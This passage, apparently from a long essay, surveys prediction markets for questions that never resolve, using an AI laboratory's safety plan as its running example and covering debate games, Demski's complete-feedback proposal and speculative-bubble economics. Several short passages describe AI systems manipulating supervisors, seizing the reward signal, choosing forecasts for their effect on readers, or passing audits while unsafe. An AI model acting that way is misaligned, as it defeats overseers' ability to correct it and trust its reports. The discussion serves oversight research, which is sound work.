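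The exchange could set a deadline for each move, but a player with a good case might then run out of time. Suppose the claim is that some locked file on a server has no password that opens it. Even if every file has a password, the verifier can name the file with the longest one, and the falsifier may not find that password before the deadline. Deadlines also don't guarantee early payment. In the deception game, Ben could promptly name every day for the next thousand years, and the exchange would have to wait a thousand years to see who won.

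The game gives a sound price when counterexamples are quick to find and check. A claim that a piece of code handles every input correctly might qualify, if testers can usually find the bugs. A claim about long-run safety does not qualify, because the most important counterexamples may not appear until far in the future.

### True claims that no program can defend

Even if every game ended, for some claims neither side would have a winning program. *Undecidable problems* (2012), a survey of questions that no program can answer in general, describes a three-move game by Michael Rabin in which one player can always win but no program can compute the winning moves.

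A simpler example uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this in every case. But it is easy to prove that for every program, there is a number of steps such that if the program is still running after that many steps, it will never stop. If the program stops, the number of steps it takes works, and if it never stops, any number works.

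In the game, the falsifier names a program, the verifier names a number of steps, and the falsifier tries to show that the program stops later than that. A verifier that always won would have to compute, for every program, a number of steps within which the program stops if it ever stops. Running each program for that many steps would then solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. No falsifier can always win either, because whatever program it names first, some verifier will answer with a large enough number.

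The price of this claim still converges, but no theorem gives the limit. An overseer who read the price as a probability could therefore assign a low probability to a claim that a student can prove in two lines. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave open what these limits mean. They show that the limits can't follow the ordinary rules of probability, under which the chance that some x passes a test equals the limit, as n grows, of the chance that some x up to n passes. There may instead be a gap between the highest price a buyer would bid and the lowest price a seller would ask.

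Keeping more of the ordinary rules creates its own problem. MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises a theorem by Sawin and Demski about coherent, computable beliefs. If such beliefs approach certainty in every true "for every" claim of level one, then in the limit they must also give very low probabilities to some short, true claims of the form "for every, there is".

Letting players take back moves would solve the halting example. The verifier first names zero steps, in effect betting that the program never stops. If the falsifier shows that it stops at step 5,000, the verifier takes back the zero, names 5,000 and wins. Berardi, Coquand and Hayashi (2010) prove in *Games with 1-backtracking* that a rule of this kind gives players computable winning strategies in a class of games that lacked them. These games cover many common non-constructive proofs, though not all. In a betting market, however,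 the exchange couldn't safely pay the winner of a game that the loser might still reopen. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention such games only as a way to measure a mathematical theory's strength by how much money a trader could make from following it.

### What a defence costs

In the theoretical market, traders can use any strategy for free. In practice, finding a winning move can be expensive, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh worry that this will distort prices. Suppose a trader knows she can defend a claim, but only after spending $3,000 on computing. If she plans to buy 10,000 shares that each pay $1 when she wins, she must recover 30 cents per share, so she will pay at most 70 cents for each one even though she is sure to win. If she plans to buy 100,000 shares, the computing costs only 3 cents per share. The distortion is worst in small markets, and obscure oversight questions would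 probably have them.

They suggest a separate market for strategies, so that traders can see what a defence costs and add it back to the price. This might also make an automated market maker like Hanson's possible. It takes the other side of every trade, so it would hold shares in games, and it isn't obvious what strategy it should play.

The same problem appears in their 2026 paper on information markets, where AI models earn rewards for information that improves a person's decision. In one example, the right option is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A cheap argument supports the right option, another cheap argument refutes it, and a third answers the refutation but costs 100 to present. No model will offer the first argument, because defending it costs far more than the decision is worth, so the person chooses the wrong option. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that such losses can't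 exceed some measure of what it costs to defend the right answer, but have not yet done so. Even that guarantee would be weak for a research plan whose safety takes years of experiments to defend, because the limit on losses would be high.

### Who committed the crime

Some claims don't fit the game. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh end their 2024 paper with the example "Bob committed the crime". No future observation will reveal whether he did, and the claim isn't built from checkable facts using "there is" and "for every", so the players would have nothing to name. People care about the claim because it bears on things they can observe, such as whether evidence against Bob will turn up or whether office supplies will go missing if someone hires him. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call it a "useful fiction" that captures what these observations have in common, a hidden factor that statisticians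 call a latent variable.

*Latent variables for prediction markets*, a 2023 forum post, proposes a market for claims that no finite check can decide. Traders bet on both the hidden variable and observable indicators of it, and a statistical model connects the two. Suppose the price of Bob's guilt is 30 cents, and the model gives an 80 percent chance of finding evidence if he is guilty and 10 percent if he is innocent. A share in "evidence will turn up" should then cost 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31 cents. If the evidence turns up, the implied chance of guilt rises to 0.24/0.31, or 77 percent.

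But the evidence share would also cost 31 cents if the price of guilt were 50 cents and the two chances were 50 and 12 percent. Trading on this one indicator can't show which price of guilt is right. More indicators can narrow the range if the model correctly describes how they depend on one another. Even then, the hidden factor may not be guilt. If the police suspect Bob and search only his house, their suspicion may predict the evidence as well as his guilt does.

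A commenter on *Latent variables for prediction markets* was extremely sceptical that such a model could improve on ordinary markets in the indicators, including conditional ones. The commenter argued that on a question such as whether China will invade Taiwan, the indicators depend on one another in ways too complicated for a simple model. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh regard the general problem as open, and think that a market able to choose its own hidden variables and settle bets on them would essentially do the work of an intelligent agent. For the laboratory's research plan, the indicators would be audits and test results. A market could predict all of them well with a hidden variable that traders might call "safety" even though it measures how good the AI system is at passing audits.

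## The view that a judge is only another trader

If traders can bet only on audits and test results, the market has no direct way to correct a mistaken idea of safety. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, would let a supervisor bet on "safety" itself. His series of forum posts, *Pointing at Normativity*, builds on logical induction, in which Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Demski treats whoever settles a question as another trader, with more money than the rest. On this view, a question stays open only because no trader has enough money to settle it, and judges with less money can still partly settle it.

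### Resolution as a purchase

Suppose one trader buys a YES share at price p and another sells one short, which means taking p now in return for a promise to deliver a share later. If the claim is true, Demski's judge offers $1 for every YES share. The buyer sells to the judge and makes 1 − p, while the short seller has to pay $1 for a share to deliver and loses 1 − p.

If the claim is false, the judge sells without limit at any price above zero, and the price falls to zero. The buyer has lost p. The short seller can deliver a worthless share and keep p. At a price of 30 cents, one trader gains 70 cents and the other loses 70 if the claim is true, and 30 cents goes the other way if it is false. An ordinary prediction market has exactly the same payoffs. (To stop the price from rising above $1, the judge would also sell at anything higher.)

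The judge needs a large balance but doesn't have to lose any of it, because the winning traders' profits come from the losing traders. On an exchange that redeems pairs, the judge can buy a YES share for $1, get the matching NO share for nothing, and redeem the two for $1.

In the usual theory of probability, an observation makes a claim certain, and the reasoner adjusts other probabilities to fit. Demski draws on a looser theory, radical probabilism, in which evidence can change a probability without making any claim certain. For instance, an auditor who has read an AI system's logs might be 70 percent confident that the system has hidden nothing. She can't honestly settle the question, but she can buy when the price is below 0.70 and sell when it is above.

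A judge can also be soft because it has limited money. In Hanson's market maker with b = 10, a judge with $20 can buy 26.23 YES shares and raise the price from 0.50 to 0.93. An opponent can then buy the same number of NO shares, starting at 7 cents each, and bring the price back to 0.50 for $6.23. A judge who is sure of a claim but has little money therefore can't keep the claim's price near 1 for long if others disagree.

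### Collectors and investors

A trader who buys a share of "the plan is safe" at 40 cents is in effect predicting that someone will later pay more. If she sells it at 60 cents, the second buyer's purchase is evidence that she was right. That purchase is also a prediction if the second buyer hopes to sell at 80. Only a buyer who never resells provides evidence without making a prediction. Demski therefore uses the word "judgement" for both predictions and evidence. A simple judgement might be a rule that buys below 3 cents and sells above 5 cents.

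Demski places traders on a range from collectors to investors. Collectors buy a claim for what they think it is worth, and investors buy it to resell. The theorem prover in logical induction is a pure collector, because it spends whatever it takes to bring proved sentences to $1 and never tries to make a profit.

Demski's "Occam traders" are close to the collectors' end. They look for short descriptions of sentences and spend more on sentences that have them. They get their money back when a sentence is later proved. Undecidable sentences never pay out, but the traders' purchases still keep the prices up. Someone who trusts simplicity as a guide to truth would count this as useful partial evidence.

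Demski rejects the idea that investors are the only traders in touch with reality. Investors profit by anticipating what others will pay, so some traders, called collectors, must value the claim for another reason. If an open question attracts no collectors, its price depends entirely on hopes of resale.

Collectors and investors can be hard to tell apart. A program that buys "the plan is safe" at 70 cents and holds it might be a collector, or an investor waiting for the price to reach 90. Demski doesn't expect there to be a fully objective test, because the classification depends on how an observer chooses to interpret the trader's behaviour.

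### Letting the supervisor add any trader

Demski's oversight proposal, complete feedback, treats an AI system's beliefs as a market. A supervisor can correct the system by adding any trader, and that trader can bet on any claim the system represents.

Most training gives feedback on only some claims. In reinforcement learning, for example, the system receives rewards and observations and must infer what explains them. "The user wants a safe plan" and "whatever the user will reward is good" may predict the same rewards. The second idea could lead the system to manipulate the user or take control of the reward signal, and no further reward can rule it out. Under complete feedback, which can cover any claim, the supervisor can bet against the second idea directly. The supervisor can also cancel a harmful trader by adding one that computes its orders and places the opposite ones, selling 10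 shares whenever the harmful trader buys 10.

Demski argues that this is necessary but not sufficient for a system that people can reliably correct. A trader with a large budget could gain influence by buying claims that lead the system to manipulate its supervisor into rewarding them. Demski wants the system to learn which feedback is legitimate and not to trust feedback it would get through manipulation, but the supervisor still has to notice such traders and bet against them.

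Nobody can inspect every trader, so the system also has to generalise from the corrections it receives. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, an earlier post by Demski, considers adding a second set of hypotheses that predict which of the first set are harmful. This fails if people can't correct the second set, because those hypotheses may be just as harmful. If hypotheses instead judge one another and themselves, the system's trust in a hypothesis can depend on its existing trust in that same hypothesis. Demski doesn't explain in the post how to update such a system.

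In the same post, Demski points out a gap in learning theory. Standard results limit how badly a learner will predict its observations, but offer no similar guarantee for feedback about its hypotheses. Demski thinks a modified logical induction criterion would provide one, but lists this as an open question. Without it, a supervisor who corrects one trader cannot be sure the system will treat similar traders the same way.

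### Predictions that make themselves true

A commenter on the proposal pointed out that more than one prediction can be self-fulfilling. If a system stands up because it predicted it would, the prediction is correct. It would also have been correct if it had predicted that it would stay seated and then done so. Learning from errors can't favor either prediction, because neither produces an error.

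A market could have the same problem. Suppose a laboratory follows a plan if traders put the chance that it will do so above 50 percent. If the price is 95 percent, the laboratory follows the plan and the buyers collect, while if it is 5 percent, the laboratory drops the plan and the sellers collect. Either price would be accurate, but neither would show whether the plan is good.

Demski replied that logical induction leaves open which of several sets of balancing prices the algorithm picks, so designers can decide how to choose. A forecasting system should tell its users when more than one prediction would come true if made, and leave important choices to people. It should also take some responsibility for the effects of its predictions. This seems a reasonable answer when users know that their actions depend on the forecast, but it adds a judgment that the market can't supply.

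The commenter also worried that edits would conflict with the learning process. If training keeps making a system's beliefs more accurate and a supervisor inserts a false one, perhaps about biological weapons, training may bypass the edit. The commenter did not object to feedback used only to choose between equally accurate predictions.

Demski argues for going further because checking whether predictions are true can't exclude hypotheses that use predictions as actions. Such a hypothesis might forecast accurately and still choose its forecasts for their effect on readers. Demski also notes that users can turn even a pure forecaster into something like an agent by asking it how to achieve their goals.

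The worry about edits is strongest for questions that resolve. An inserted trader with false beliefs will lose money on those questions, and its influence will shrink unless the supervisor keeps funding it. On questions that never resolve, no payout counts against the trader, so the supervisor's correction lasts longer, even if it is mistaken.

### Defending a floor with $100

Suppose the designers of a market trust a judge who gives "the plan is safe" at least a 5 percent chance, and they provide $100 for the judge to defend that floor by trading. The judge bids 5 cents for every YES share on offer, so the money buys 2,000 shares. All the other traders think the shares are worthless and want to sell.

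Creating a pair and selling its YES share for 5 cents ties up 95 cents, so the sellers need 2,000 × $0.95 = $1,900 to use up the defender's budget. If they have $3,000, they can do this with $1,100 left over, and the price falls from the floor to the next highest bid.

If the sellers have $1,000, they can sell only about 1,050 shares. The defender buys them for $53 and keeps the price from falling below the floor, even though the sellers began with ten times as much money. Sellers with $50 would use up less than $3 of the defender's budget.

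A budget of B can defend a price floor of f against sellers with up to B × (1 − f)/f. With $100, the defender can hold a floor of 0.50 against sellers with $100, but a floor of 0.90 against only about $11. A modest endowment can therefore keep a claim's price from falling close to 0, but holding the price close to 1 takes much more money.

None of these figures depends on whether the plan is safe. If the market keeps adding questions that resolve, however, money gradually moves to better judges. Suppose the defender buys 100 shares in each new claim at 5 cents a share. If one claim in ten proves true, each $5 brings back $10 on average, and the defender's budget grows. If only one in fifty proves true, each $5 brings back $2 on average, and the defender eventually runs out of money. If the claims never resolve, the defender gets nothing back and can't pay for more than 20 of them, however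 good its judgment is.

Another commenter raised a similar objection to Demski's suggestion that logical induction could model philosophical reasoning. Proofs correct the traders in mathematics, but the commenter argued that nothing seems to ground philosophical conclusions except the intuitions people start with, so people with different intuitions would reach different answers even to questions that should have a single answer. The floor example supports this objection for any claim that has no logical or causal link to questions that resolve.

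Money is an imperfect measure of trust even when questions resolve. A writer who otherwise sees logical induction as a good model of science noted that ten versions of a theory can all be nearly true but must share one pool of money. Contrarian traders can also grow richer than conventional ones who are right more often, since a trader profits most by being right when others are wrong.

### When unlimited money is safe

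A trader with unlimited money could keep a price from falling below any chosen level, however many traders sold. The theorem prover in logical induction already acts like such a trader without wrecking the market. Demski's explanation is that the prover never reverses its position.

Suppose an unlimited judge valued a claim at 40 cents on odd days and 60 cents on even days. The swing trader from the convergence proof could take money from this judge forever. It couldn't do this to a judge who always buys at 5 cents and never sells, because traders can sell shares to that judge but can't buy them back from it at a lower price.

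Two unlimited judges who disagree create the same opportunity, even if neither ever reverses. Suppose the prover refutes a claim and will sell it at any price above zero, but an unlimited floor trader keeps bidding 5 cents for it. A third trader can buy a million shares at 1 cent, sell them at 5 cents for a profit of $40,000, and do it again. Preventing this requires that no unlimited trader buy at a higher price than another will sell. One can defend a floor of 5 cents while another defends a ceiling of 90 cents, but the floor trader must stop bidding if the prover refutes the claim.

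Demski calls such traders "inexploitable", in a weaker sense than in logical induction, whose criterion rules out prices that never change. The posts don't define this weaker sense, but it would protect the market from being drained of money, not from a bad judge. The plan could be unsafe even if a trader buys "the plan is safe" without limit at 0.90 and never reverses.

### Where a judge's money should come from

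*A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science* (2026) proposes a way for judges to earn their money. It pairs a market on a broad idea, which never resolves, with markets on experiments, which do. A researcher may trade on her experiment's result before anyone else knows it, but must put the profits into options on the broad idea. Before the experiment, she states which result would support the idea and which would count against it. If the result supports the idea, she receives calls, which gain value when the idea's price rises. Otherwise, she receives puts, which gain value when it falls. The dealers who supply the options trade in the same direction to limit their risk, and this moves the idea's price.

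The researcher is a soft judge whose budget depends on how much others were willing to bet on her experiment. The post argues that careless work wouldn't pay, because her options are valuable only if later results agree with hers. But this rewards her for predicting other researchers' results. If they all use the same flawed test of safety, a careful experiment that exposes the flaw could lose her money for years. She can also cash in her options, and the dealers then no longer need the positions that moved the price. This makes her partly an investor, even though the rules force her to buy like a collector.

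Demski has since turned to the question of when a judge deserves trust. The MATS fellowship programme's page on this research, *Abram Demski*, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. The aim is to work out when one should trust the other.

In *what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post, Demski reports work with Anson Berns on this model. They take a criterion of trustworthiness from earlier research on deference and ask which designs would satisfy it. Demski acknowledges that the model still does not account for self-fulfilling predictions. It also deals only with choosing the right goal for training, not with whether the trained system will pursue it.

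A good criterion would help a designer decide whom to fund, but the designer would have to apply it using beliefs the market hasn't tested. For a claim with no link to anything that resolves, Demski's view therefore depends on the assumption that the designer gave enough money to traders with sound judgment.

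## The view that an unresolved price is a resale price

In Demski's account, an investor buys a claim because someone else may later pay more for it. Economists have long studied how such buying affects prices. Most of their models concern company shares that pay dividends, but they are also relevant to unresolved questions, since a trader who expects no payout from a claim can profit only by reselling it. In many of these models, the price stays above what any trader would pay for a share they could not resell.

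In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. A sensible reader ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Keynes thought investors likewise cared less about what a share would earn over its life than about what the market would pay for it a few months later.

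### What the right to resell adds to a price

Harrison and Kreps (1978) modeled this idea in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*. A share's hold-forever value to an investor is what the investor would pay for it if they could never resell it. Investors speculate, in Harrison and Kreps's sense, if the right to resell makes them willing to pay more than that. The speculative premium is the amount by which the price exceeds the highest hold-forever value among investors.

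In their example, a share pays a dividend of $1 or nothing each period, and a dollar next period is worth 75 cents today. Two groups of investors see the same dividends and agree that only the latest one helps predict the next, but they disagree about how. Each group is certain it is right, cares only about expected winnings, and has enough money to buy every share, but nobody can sell short.

Let q0 be the chance a group gives to a dividend next period if there was none this period, and q1 the chance it gives if there was one. Its hold-forever values in the two states, V0 and V1, satisfy

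V0 = 0.75 × [(1 − q0) × V0 + q0 × (1 + V1)]

V1 = 0.75 × [(1 − q1) × V0 + q1 × (1 + V1)]

| | After no dividend | After a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's chance of a dividend next | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Group 2's chance of a dividend next | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Group 1's hold-forever value | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Group 2's hold-forever value | 1.45 | 1.91 |
| Market price | 1.85 | 2.08 |

Group 2 values the share more highly in both states. If it always held every share, the price would be 1.45 after a period with no dividend and 1.91 after a dividend. At those prices, group 1 would expect to profit by buying at 1.45, holding the share until it collects the next dividend, and then selling to group 2 for 1.91. Group 1 values this plan at 1.75 today, so competition among its members raises the no-dividend price to at least 1.75. Group 2 can now plan to sell at 1.75 whenever a dividend fails to arrive, which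 makes the share worth 2.03 to it after a dividend. That in turn raises what group 1 will pay, and the prices keep rising in ever smaller steps.

The process ends when the price in each state equals the most that either group would pay, counting both the next dividend and the next price. Group 1 is the higher bidder after a period with no dividend, and group 2 after a dividend:

P0 = 0.75 × [1/2 × P0 + 1/2 × (1 + P1)]

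P1 = 0.75 × [1/4 × P0 + 3/4 × (1 + P1)]

The solution is P0 = 24/13 and P1 = 27/13, or about 1.85 and 2.08. At these prices, the group that isn't holding the share would pay only 1.69 for it in either state. The premium is roughly 40 cents in the first state and 17 cents in the second.

This price swings between two levels forever. Logical induction rules that out because a trader could profit without limit by buying low and selling high. Here, a trader who waits to sell gives up interest. An investor in group 1 who pays 1.85 expects that next period she is equally likely to have a share worth 1.85 or a dividend and a share worth 3.08 together. The average is 2.46, and money next period is worth 75 percent as much today, which makes it 1.85, so she expects only to break even.

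The prices in the example depend heavily on who has money. An online economics lecture from QuantEcon reworks it for the case in which the more hopeful group can't afford all the shares. The less hopeful group then sets the price at 1.00 in both states, which is less than either group would pay for a share to keep. The same beliefs can therefore produce prices that differ by a factor of about two. Harrison and Kreps also assume that all investors know what the price will be after every possible run of dividends, which they call a heroic assumption.

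### A steady price above every valuation

A price can include a premium even when it never moves. *Understanding Speculative Bubbles* (Werner, 2026) gives a more symmetrical example with a discount factor of 0.9. After a period with no dividend, one trader puts the chance of a dividend at 3/4 and the other at 1/4. After a dividend, they swap estimates. In both states, the more optimistic trader puts the chance at 3/4, so the price satisfies P = 0.9 × (P + 3/4) and is always 6.75.

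Neither trader would ever pay more than 4.91 for a share they had to keep. Both expect dividends in about half of all periods over the long run, but the market price of 6.75 is right for a share that pays in three periods out of four. The price therefore implies a dividend rate that both traders reject. In the terms used here, the price has converged perfectly, but it is unsound according to both traders' own beliefs.

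Werner proves that a premium must arise if no trader is sure to keep the highest hold-forever value. This condition isn't necessary, because Harrison and Kreps's example has a premium even though group 2 always has the highest value. If the asset has a known final date, the premium disappears just before the last payment, when nobody is left to resell to, but a question that never resolves has no such date.

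### Why disagreement can last

Harrison and Kreps simply assume that the two groups never change their minds. In *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, Scheinkman and Xiong (2002) trace the disagreement to overconfidence. Their traders estimate a company's underlying profits from its dividends and two other signals. Everyone sees both signals, but each group overestimates the precision of a different one.

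In a market on the laboratory's research plan, one group of traders might trust inspections of the AI system's logs, while another trusts tests of its behaviour. Each group would raise its estimate more than the other when the method it trusts gave a good result. Each would therefore be the more hopeful group at times, and would expect to sell to the other at some point.

Even small disagreements can support a large premium. Suppose each sale brings a gain of G, and a dollar received at the next sale is worth D today. The next buyer also pays for the right to resell, worth B, so B = D × (G + B), which gives B = G × D/(1 − D). If traders sell whenever they can gain 10 cents and D is 0.80, the right is worth 40 cents. If they sell for a gain of 1 cent, the wait is much shorter, and with D at 0.98 the right is worth 49 cents. In the limit of no trading costs, traders sell as soon as their opinions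 cross, for almost no gain, but they sell so often that the premium is still large.

The premium rises with the traders' overconfidence and with the volatility of the company's underlying profits, and it falls when interest rates rise. To estimate its possible size, Scheinkman and Xiong use an experiment in which people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure of, but only 60 percent of the ranges contained the right answer. In their model, traders this overconfident would produce a premium about eight times the volatility of the share's underlying value. This figure may be too high because the traders in the model don't mind risk.

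In the same calibration, a trading tax of slightly more than 1 percent makes trades much rarer but lowers the premium by only about 10 percent, because traders wait for larger gains. The published version, *Overconfidence and speculative bubbles* (2003), stresses that premiums come with heavy trading and volatile prices. Heavy trading on an open question is therefore not good evidence that its price reflects good information.

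A Chinese market in the 2000s, which Werner reviews, fits this description. In 2005 and 2006, 18 companies issued put warrants, which gave holders the right to sell shares at a fixed price. The stock market then rose so far that this right became practically worthless. Traders still paid high prices for the warrants, and some warrants had a turnover rate more than 300 times that of stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. All of them were due to expire within two years, so even a fixed and fairly close settlement date did not keep their prices near zero. But the exchanges prohibited short selling, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if sceptics could have bet against the warrants.

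### What traders learn from payments

Regular payments can reduce a premium. *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning* (Morris, 1995) models a share that pays $1 each period with a fixed but unknown probability, and otherwise pays nothing. After s dividends in t periods, one trader estimates this probability as (s + 1)/(t + 2) and the other as (s + 1/2)/(t + 1). Statisticians regard both as reasonable rules for someone who starts out knowing nothing about the probability.

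Both traders initially estimate the chance of a dividend at 50 percent. After one period with a dividend, their estimates are 67 and 75 percent, and after one period without a dividend, they are 33 and 25 percent. The second trader reacts more strongly to the record, so her estimate is higher after good runs and lower after bad ones. Each can foresee selling to the other, which raises the price before any dividend has arrived. If we scale prices so that a share certain to pay every period costs $1, each trader would pay 50 cents to buy the share and keep it, but at an interest rate of 5 percent its market price is 54 cents.

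After 60 dividends in 100 periods, the two estimates nearly agree, at 59.8 and 59.9 percent. Morris proves that the premium shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and that the price approaches the true value. Returns on newly listed shares fit this pattern. Morris cites figures from the economist Jay Ritter showing that these shares did worse than the market by an average of 17 percent over their first three years. The gap was 34 percent for companies less than a year old and 4 percent for those more than twenty years old. Investors presumably disagree more about a company with a short history, though young companies differ from old ones in other ways too.

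A claim that never pays gives traders nothing comparable to learn from. This doesn't create a premium by itself. If Morris's two traders never saw whether a dividend was paid, they would both stay at 50 percent and have no reason to trade. A premium requires opinions to change. On an open question, they change in response to audits, arguments and other indirect news, which traders interpret differently. A share's dividends eventually show whose interpretation was better. Traders in the laboratory's plan could disagree as much about the tenth audit as about the first, because no payment would have shown who had interpreted the first one correctly.

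Learning can also fail when payments arrive. Werner reports that the premium vanishes over time if every trader's starting beliefs leave room for the truth and the traders agree on which possibilities to rule out. If their beliefs exclude the truth, the premium can last indefinitely. For example, traders who all assume that passing audits means being safe could learn a great deal about audits and still never consider that an unsafe AI could pass them.

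All these models need someone to believe that the share might pay. If everyone knows that a claim will never pay anything, the lowest price consistent with Harrison and Kreps's equations is zero, and any higher price must be a rational bubble, which grows at the rate of interest. A prediction market differs from a stock market here because the exchange will pay $1 for a pair of YES and NO shares at any time, whether or not the question ever resolves.

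### What changes when traders can buy NO

The main objection to applying this theory to prediction markets is that it assumes traders cannot sell short. In Harrison and Kreps's model, pessimists can only refuse to buy, so the price reflects the optimists' views. On Polymarket, anyone who thinks YES is too expensive can buy NO.

The objection succeeds if a question is sure to resolve soon. Suppose one trader puts the chance of YES at 60 percent and another at 50 percent, and hopes of resale have pushed YES up to 65 cents. NO then costs 35 cents, but it is worth 40 cents to the first trader and 50 cents to the second, even if they can never resell it. Both will buy NO, which pushes the price of YES down to 60 cents or less. The price of YES therefore can't stay above the most that either trader would pay for it without the option to resell.

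Creating pairs also prevents YES and NO from both being overpriced. Scheinkman and Xiong describe two companies whose uncertain profits exactly offset each other, so their combined profits are certain. Without short selling, the shares of both carry a premium, and together they cost more than the shares of a parent company that owns them both. They suggest that something similar may explain why, in the late 1990s, the market sometimes valued a parent company at less than its stake in an internet subsidiary.

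Now suppose the two traders think the question has only a 20 percent chance of ever resolving. If they had to keep their shares, YES would be worth 12 cents to the first trader and 10 cents to the second, and NO would be worth 8 cents and 10 cents. The prices still add up to $1, so they might again be 65 and 35 cents. Both shares then cost several times what anyone would pay to keep them. Buying NO at 35 cents makes sense only for a trader who expects to sell it for more, or to complete a pair later by buying YES cheaply. Being able to buy NO makes the pessimists speculators too, but it doesn't restore the payout that made the price trustworthy in the first case.

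Harrison and Kreps expected that speculation would continue if traders could sell short, but would be harder to see. Nutz and Scheinkman (2019), in *Shorting in Speculative Markets*, work out how short selling affects the price. Their traders can go long or short, but pay a holding cost that grows with the square of the position. The cost represents the capital a position ties up and the risk it carries, and it can be higher for short positions than for long ones.

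In one of their examples, both sides face the same cost and every long position has a matching short one, as with YES and NO shares. The asset pays the square of a number that fluctuates until a final date. Suppose the number starts at 1. Optimists expect it to rise to 2, pessimists expect it to stay at 1, and both think its variance will be 1. The expected payoff is the square of the expected number plus the variance, so optimists expect 2² + 1 = 5 and pessimists expect 1² + 1 = 2.

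If they can trade only once, the price is the average of the two, 3.50. If they can trade continuously, the price falls to 3.25, the expected payoff for someone who thinks the number will rise by 1/2. Nutz and Scheinkman explain that short sellers also have a valuable option, the chance to buy back later at a price they consider too low. Here, that option is worth more to short sellers than the chance to resell is to buyers.

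The two sides keep trading with each other. The optimists start with 1.5 units and hold 2.25 if the number has risen to 2 halfway through. Short selling has turned the premium into a discount, but the traders still change their positions whenever the number changes, and the price keeps moving.

If short positions cost more than long ones, optimists regain some of their influence. When a short position costs three times as much to hold as a long one of the same size, the optimists' forecast gets three quarters of the weight in the price. Prediction markets have a similar imbalance for unlikely claims. If YES trades at 5 cents, a pessimist must tie up 95 cents for each NO share, 19 times what an optimist ties up for each YES share. (The comparison is loose, since costs in the model depend on the number of shares and not on their price.)

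Nutz and Scheinkman also show that short selling matters less than earlier work suggested. If holding more of the asset never becomes harder for buyers, the most optimistic traders set the price even when others can sell short. If holding costs rise with the size of the position, resale can lower the price even when nobody can sell short, because buyers who expect to want more later can wait. In a market that opened only once, they would have to buy it all at the start.

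They connect their model to the American mortgage crisis. In 2005 and 2006, new contracts made it much easier to bet against securities backed by risky home loans, and the prices of these securities collapsed in 2007. The timing is consistent with a premium that lasted until pessimists could trade, although the loans were also going bad. For open questions, NO shares weaken the case that prices will be too high, but prices still depend on resale, which can push them in either direction.

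### Why short-lived traders lean on public news

Dependence on resale also affects which evidence gets into the price. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) studies traders who sell before the asset pays off. They care about the next price, which depends on what the next traders expect the following price to be. Today's price is therefore an average forecast of an average forecast, which generally differs from the average forecast of the final payoff.

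Suppose an AI system's true safety score is 80 out of 100, but a published audit gives it 40. Each trader also has private evidence as precise as the audit, and this evidence averages 80 across all traders.

1. A trader who will be paid according to the true score should go halfway between the audit and her own evidence. The average estimate is 60.
2. A trader who will be paid according to that average estimate has to guess what evidence the others have. Her best guess is her own estimate of the true score. She knows that the others will go halfway from there to the audit, so her forecast lies halfway between 40 and her own estimate. The average forecast is 50.
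3. A trader who will be paid according to the average forecast in step 2 goes halfway towards the audit once more, and the average falls to 45.

After ten rounds, the average is 40.04. The traders' private evidence is right on average, but it has almost no influence left, because each trader knows that everyone has seen the audit but they can't know what else the others have seen.

Allen and colleagues find the same failure in a full market model with rational, risk-averse traders and noisy prices. An earlier version, *Beauty Contests, Bubbles and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (2003), uses it to explain why prices overreact to public information. The effect depends on traders selling before the payoff. A patient trader in an ordinary prediction market can hold her shares until the question resolves, which gives her good reason to act on her private evidence. If the question never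 resolves, even the most patient trader has to sell to someone else. A market that follows the laboratory's plan could therefore settle close to the verdict of the best-known audit, even if most of its traders privately had good evidence that the audit was wrong.

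## How far an unresolved price can drift between bid and ask

If everyone knows a claim will never pay, any price above zero is a rational bubble. Economists' results leave almost no room for a bubble in a share that can never be worth more than a dollar. But ruling out bubbles does not determine the price of a claim that rarely or never resolves. There is a wide gap between the most a patient buyer would bid and the least a patient seller would accept, and nothing pulls the price towards any particular point within it.

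### Why a bubble has to keep growing

In *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets*, Hirano and Toda (2024) split an asset's price into two parts, P = V + B. V is the present value of everything the asset will ever pay. B is the bubble, the present value of the asset's price in the infinitely distant future. A bubble pays nothing, so traders hold it only if it grows as fast as their savings would. At an interest rate r, a bubble of B today must average B × (1 + r)^t after t years.

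Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, gives an example with two traders. A share pays $1 a year, and a dollar next year is worth 50 cents today, so all future payments are worth $1 today. Yet the price could be $2 now, $3 next year, then $5, then $9. Someone who pays $2 now will have a $1 dividend and a $3 share next year, which together are worth $2 today. The first trader can secure $2 by selling now and leaving the market, and the second can break even by doing the same a year later. Their gains add up to $2, but the share's payments are worth only $1 today. The two plans are inconsistent because each trader needs the other to keep buying.

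Tirole proves that no bubble can exist among a finite number of rational traders who plan ahead and start from the same beliefs. Harrison and Kreps's investors start from different beliefs, so this result does not rule out their speculative premium. Bubbles also become possible with an endless supply of new traders. In Tirole (1985), *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations*, each generation buys the asset when young and sells it when old. A bubble can last if, without it, the economy would grow faster than the interest rate. Otherwise, the bubble eventually costs more than the young can save. Pham and Toda (2025), in *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'*, give a counterexample to one of Tirole's claims about assets that pay dividends, but confirm his results on assets that pay nothing.

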